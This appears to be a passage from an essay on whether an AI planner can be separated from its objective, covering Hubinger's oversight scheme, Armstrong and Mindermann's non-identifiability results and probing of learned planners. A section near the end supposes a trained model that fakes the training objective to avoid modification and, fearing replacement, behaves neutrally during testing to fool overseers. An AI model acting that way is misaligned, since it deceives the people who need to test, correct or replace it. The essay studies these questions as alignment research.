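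Another kind of disadvantage comes from the content of the values, and a perfect planner would not remove it. Suppose two haulage firms have equally good planners, but only one firm is willing to break the speed limit to win business. Each planner finds the best plan by its own firm's standards, so each firm may be fully satisfied and the score may be 0. But if the speeding firm grows 10% faster each year, it will be 2.6 times as large as its rival after ten years. V_y measures how well things go by the standards of y, and this can differ from how much influence y ends up with.

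Writers on the long-run future have recently given this worry more attention. People want to stay alive, avoid causing suffering and have time to reflect before they act, so competitors without these concerns can use strategies that people would refuse to copy. The extreme case is a competitor that values only expansion and burns resources as fast as it can to expand faster. Anyone who wants the resources for another purpose would defeat that purpose by copying this strategy. Negotiation does not help either, because a competitor that values expansion for its own sake gains nothing from restraint, whereas both sides in an arms race would usually prefer to spend less on weapons.

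How much this matters depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as whether defending resources will be easier than seizing them. Christiano discusses several of these cases and concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption is not really true but is close enough to serve as a working approximation. He adds that a majority need not match a minority's strategy if it can stop the minority from using it. Some readers thought the same cases showed the assumption to be mostly false. One of their examples is a duel between two equally fast gunmen, in which copying the strategy "shoot first" does not help the one who starts second.

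Equal satisfaction and equal influence are therefore different aims, and a planner may have to give up one to achieve the other. To keep the two haulage firms the same size, the planner would have to stop the speeding firm from following its best plan. It would then be acting on a preference about the firms' sizes that neither firm's objective contains.

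## Whether preferences belong to the planner or to its objective

We can't say that a planner acts on a preference missing from its objective unless we know where the objective ends and the planner begins. The four-plan example stipulates this boundary. The firm supplies four utilities, and the planner does everything after that. But an overseer might find a finished system that nobody built in two parts, and see it send the lorry north to supplier X every day. The system might have the objective "time" and a planner that favours X, or it might have a neutral planner and an objective that partly favours X. The planner violates symmetry in the first case and satisfies it in the second, although the lorry does the same thing in both.

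### Planner-reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem for people. An observer wants to work out both what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Further observation then adds nothing. A planner-reward pair (p, R) consists of a planner and a reward function, and it is compatible with the policy π if

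p(R) = π.

They prove (Theorem 1) that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner returns π when given that reward function. One such planner returns π for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore places no restriction on the reward. A firm whose lorry always takes plan 1 might want "south" and have a planner that returns plan 1 whatever the firm wants.

An observer who wants to help the person has no safe policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy the observer follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. In the lorry example, the largest possible regret is 1. The chances of going north and going south add up to 1, so the regret is 0.5 or more under at least one of the two objectives.

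Three compatible pairs are easy to construct for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. For a lorry that always takes plan 1, they are:

| Planner | Rewards for plans 1 to 4 | Regret by those rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its reward and returns plan 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

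The same constructions work for tasks with many steps. In each situation, the greedy planner's reward function gives 1 for doing what the person does there and 0 for anything else. The planner needs no foresight, because the reward function contains the whole policy. So the same behaviour can come from a perfect planner, a planner that does the worst it can, or one that isn't trying to achieve anything.

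### Why a preference for simple descriptions does not help

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not exclude the degenerate pairs, even though those pairs look contrived. They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair.

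In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair is only slightly more complex than the policy, because adding a few lines of code to the policy, such as "ignore the reward and do this", produces the pair.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could rig a language so that the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes a million characters. The result therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages. Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations:

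- attach a constant reward to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to a reward
- apply a planner to a reward
- reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward
- turn a policy into the planner that always returns it
- turn a policy into the reward for following it

Combinations of these convert any compatible pair into each of the degenerate pairs, and the fourth converts the pair into its own negative. A language is c-reasonable if none of these conversions lengthens the shortest description by more than c. Converting the simplest compatible pair therefore gives each degenerate pair a description at most c longer than the minimum. How small c must be is a matter of judgement. I find the assumption that c is small easy to accept, since picking the largest item in a list takes only a loop and a comparison in most programming languages.

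Suppose the policy takes 5,000 bits to describe, each degenerate pair takes 5,050, and a sensible account of the person's aims and biases takes 5,200. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit favours a degenerate pair over the sensible account by a factor of 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer because of the detail it would need, but they do not prove it. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to give the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so picking one account requires information that the policy doesn't contain.

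This part of the argument is weaker for software. If a program computes four utilities and takes the largest, describing it that way may be as short as any other description. But simplicity would still not distinguish the program from its negative, because "take the smallest" is just as short as "take the largest" and reversing the signs of the utilities adds almost nothing to the description's length.

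Counting running time as well as length does not solve the problem. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each available action to find out which one earns the reward, unless it can read the reward function's source code, recognise the policy encoded there and run it once. The planner that ignores its reward does not need these repeated runs at all. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the first pair on weekdays and the second at weekends.

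Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that the observer cannot learn these from observation.

### Moving a preference from the planner to the objective

We can easily move the X-favouring maximiser's preference from the planner to the objective by adding a bonus of 0.1 to every plan that uses X and giving the modified objective to the uniform maximiser.

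| Objective | Utilities of plans 1 to 4 with the bonus | Best plans |
|---|---|---|
| north | 1.1, 1, 0.1, 0 | 1 |
| south | 0.1, 0, 1.1, 1 | 3 |
| X | 1.1, 0, 1.1, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Y | 0.1, 1, 0.1, 1 | 2, 4 |
| plans 1 and 4 | 1.1, 0, 0.1, 1 | 1 |
| plans 2 and 3 | 0.1, 1, 1.1, 0 | 3 |

A planner that maximises an objective u plus a small bonus for X plans makes the same choices as one that maximises u alone and breaks ties in favour of X. This holds for any u, as long as the bonus is smaller than every gap between two distinct utilities. If plan a has higher utility than plan b, the bonus is too small to reverse their order, and if they tie, it puts an X plan ahead of a Y plan. The two planners can differ only in how they divide probability among plans that still tie after the bonus.

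The bonus has to shrink when the gaps between the plans' values shrink. Under the finer measure of time, plan 2 is worth 1 and plan 1 is worth 0.97, so a bonus of 0.1 would send the lorry to X, whereas the X-favouring maximiser would not. A fixed bonus of 0.05 instead reproduces the near-maximiser's choices, except when the best X plan is worth exactly 0.05 less than the best plan overall.

The minimiser is simpler still. With objective u, it chooses exactly as the uniform maximiser does with −u.

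Behaviour under a single objective cannot show whether a planner is neutral. We can describe any system that always returns the same plan as a uniform maximiser whose objective gives 1 to that plan and 0 to the others. The uniform maximiser satisfies both exact optimality and symmetry, so the claim that such a system contains a neutral planner is empty unless somebody has said what its objective is.

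This is a smaller problem for Hubinger's scheme than it might seem, because his overseer checks the objective as well as the planner. A uniform maximiser with the objective "time" would split its orders evenly between the suppliers. If all the orders go to X, then either the planner is not neutral or the objective is not "time", so there is a fault in one of them however the system is divided. The overseer can detect the fault without knowing which part contains it, but may need to know that to repair it. Suppose a system combines a minimiser with the objective "south", so the lorry goes north, as the firm wants. If an engineer inspects only the objective and changes "south" to "north", the lorry will go south.

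For people, where we put a preference can also matter morally. Suppose a manipulative advertisement makes a dispatcher buy from X. We could describe the dispatcher as a rational person who now likes X, or as someone with the same aims as before whose planning the advertiser has overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an action overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret. They admit that this definition has no natural zero. By its standard, failing to make the dispatcher perfectly rational also counts as overriding the dispatcher's aims.

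### Fixing the objective input by design

An AI planner can be easier to study than a person. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer studies a person who has one reward function and can't replace it, but engineers can build a planner with a documented input for the objective and supply all six objectives in turn. The planner is then defined as everything between that input and the plan. A bonus for X belongs to the planner if the planner's code adds it to whatever utilities it receives, and to the objective if it is in the customer's file.

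Changing the input distinguishes systems that looked alike. The X-favouring maximiser and the fixed planner both return plan 1 for "north", but for "south" the maximiser returns plan 3 while the fixed planner still returns plan 1. The minimiser given "south" goes north, like a maximiser given "north", but the two behave differently when given the same objective.

The design has to specify what the input means as well as where it is. Many route-finding programs take a list of costs and minimise the total, and nobody would call them perverse. A minimiser is a good planner if its designers state in the manual that the numbers are costs. That statement is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and the designers can simply write it down.

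Fixing the planner also lets us recover an objective from behaviour. Suppose the exp(utility) planner picks plan 1 in 73% of cases and plan 2 in the other 27%. The utility of plan 1 minus that of plan 2 is then ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. If the planner used exp(2 × utility), the same choices would imply a difference of 0.5, and with exp(−utility) the difference would be −1.

Even when the planner is known, behaviour can't distinguish between objectives for which the planner produces the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses this limit to define how much a known planner reveals. For the exp(utility) planner in tasks with many steps, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reports that the only remaining ambiguity is a reward-shaping potential. Observing the person in several environments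 can reduce even this ambiguity, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). When the planner is unknown, more environments do not help in the same way, and we remain uncertain even about whether the person wants a thing or its opposite.

### When the input is not the whole objective

The reply works only for systems that have such an input, and even then somebody has to decide which input counts. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) studies planners designed to have one. The planner searches for actions that a learned world model predicts will reach a target, and the researchers can change the target without retraining the model. They found that two rounds of search aimed at an intermediate target beat 30 rounds aimed at the final goal on all of their tasks.

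A separate input for the objective doesn't ensure that a planner serves all objectives equally well, because this one does better with some targets than with others. The design also lets us separate the planner from its objective in two ways, since the search procedure's objective is the intermediate target and the user's objective is the final goal. If the part that chose intermediate targets for the lorry drew them from a record of past trips, and every past trip had gone to X, the lorry would keep going to X even if the search were neutral. Whether we call the planner biased depends on whether we count the choice of targets as part of it.

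A language model's input is words, which the model has to interpret before it can plan. Suppose the firm asks for "a dependable supplier" and the model takes this to mean X. If the objective is the firm's request, interpretation is part of the planner, which may have added a preference. If the objective is whatever the model took the request to mean, the planner may be perfectly neutral. A tester could make the input precise again by writing the four utilities into the prompt, but this would show only how the model handles prompts that contain utilities, which few customers write.

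A model might also have its own objective and treat the customer's objective as information about which one it should appear to have. This was Hubinger's original worry about trained models that search internally, which researchers call mesa-optimisers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that such a model's objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data, just as an image classifier can learn that white animals are dogs if all the white animals in its training pictures are dogs. If the model also understands that it is being trained, it can behave as though it shared the training objective so that training doesn't change its own.

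Suppose such a model has the objective of making supplier X prosper and predicts that its developers will replace it if they notice. During testing, it could behave exactly like the uniform maximiser on all six objectives. Varying the input would then give the wrong answer, because it would change the model's evidence about the testers rather than the objective that guides its search.

### Can optimisation and objective be separated?

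Rohin Shah, who led the work with the myopic planner, doubted that overseers could rely on a clean division between world model, search procedure and objective. Commenting on Hubinger's 2019 proposal, he guessed that many ways of thinking intelligently do not factor easily into these parts. He had no objection to studying systems built from them for insight, but worried about treating the division as an actual plan. Hubinger answered that the division was a minor part of the essay. Shah withdrew the comment from his newsletter because he could not state clearly what bothered him, but later told Hubinger that separability was his main point of disagreement.

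In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah gives a probability of about 70%, conditional on two earlier claims, that an advanced system would be an optimiser. He reasoned that gradient descent, the usual training method, is simple and inefficient, so a system capable of sophisticated learning would have to contain a better learning process of its own. Such a system could be an optimiser without storing its objective in any one place. People, for example, pursue aims even though presumably no part of the brain holds an explicit function that the rest maximises.

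The essay *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* goes further and describes a personal value as "a subcircuit of my policy", something that influences decisions in certain situations and need not rank outcomes. On this view, asking someone to maximise their liking for sweets makes no sense, because there is no quantity to maximise. A learned lorry planner might similarly have a habit of turning towards X's depot whenever the lorry was near it. We could write an objective with a bonus for X that reproduced the planner's choices, but nothing inside the planner would correspond to that bonus, so an engineer could not find and delete it.

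Another reader suggested to Hubinger that an optimisation procedure developed around one set of values might be incomplete for others. He accepted that some procedures serve some values better, but did not think the problem was that bad. He used "optimisation procedure" to mean a concrete decision rule, such as predicting which action will produce the most value and taking it. A procedure that trained a new agent for each objective and used whatever resulted would be worse, because the new agent might pursue something simple that only resembled the objective. His answer is more reassuring about decision rules that engineers write themselves than about rules that emerge from training.

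Hubinger also describes a fallback in case competitive models turn out not to be coherent optimisers. Developers would train a model that only predicts, with no objective or optimisation procedure, and people would use what it knows to make their own decisions. A reader objected that good prediction may itself require optimisation. To forecast Apple's share price on the day of a product launch, a model might have to search for solutions to the same technical problems that Apple's engineers face.

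Shah also doubted that neutrality makes sense apart from an environment, and under Hubinger's measure it does not. I think it does for an ideal planner under the other definitions, because the uniform maximiser is exactly optimal and symmetric whatever description of the world it receives. But a planner with limited time relies on shortcuts, which suit some worlds and some objectives better than others. A learned planner's rule of avoiding the south road after noon, for example, may reflect traffic, a distaste for the south road, or training on customers who disliked it. Hubinger concedes part of this point in answering that some procedures work better for some values. A claim that a practical planner is neutral therefore has to specify the range of worlds as well as the range of objectives.

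Shah also asked why people could not tell an AI to hold back on the values it understands until it has worked out the others. This would make a neutral planner unnecessary, but the AI would have to recognise which values it understood poorly.

### Evidence from inside learned planners

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside an agent reveals what its behaviour does not. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and expect to, given the probabilities of the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect him to because he seems confident. In this hand, her two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

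If Alice were a program, reading her code might settle the matter. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But reading the code works only if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents that chance. The variables in a trained neural network have no names, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

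They often do this with probes, which are small models trained to read particular information from a network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied them to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Although the agent's developers had not given it a planning procedure, the probes could read predictions of its future behaviour, which changed step by step as it built up a plan. The agent seemed to extend several plans at once, and the researchers also found signs that it evaluated them.

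This is good evidence that training can produce a planner, but weaker evidence for a separable objective. An agent needs some standard to evaluate plans, but that standard could be spread throughout the network and tied to the rules of Sokoban, where the aim is always to get boxes onto targets.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the question, because its agent has to reach a goal on a grid. The agent did worse as the task became harder, but transforming the task without changing its difficulty did not hurt performance. This resembles the compromise of requiring symmetry only among plans that are equally hard to find. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with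 this map. When the model reasoned before acting, its internal activity shifted from encoding locations towards encoding the next move.

Reading a goal's location from a network shows that the network contains this information, but not that it is separate from everything else. A stronger test would be to overwrite the location inside the network, leave the prompt unchanged, and see whether the agent travels to the new location as efficiently as it did to the old one. If it does so for every location on the grid, we would have good reason to call that part of the network its objective. If it gets lost, or travels efficiently only to places where goals often appeared in training, then the part that represents the goal and the part that plans are not separate as Hubinger's scheme requires. Even a successful test would cover only one kind of objective, since a place on a grid is much easier to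 represent than a firm's views on speed, safety and suppliers.
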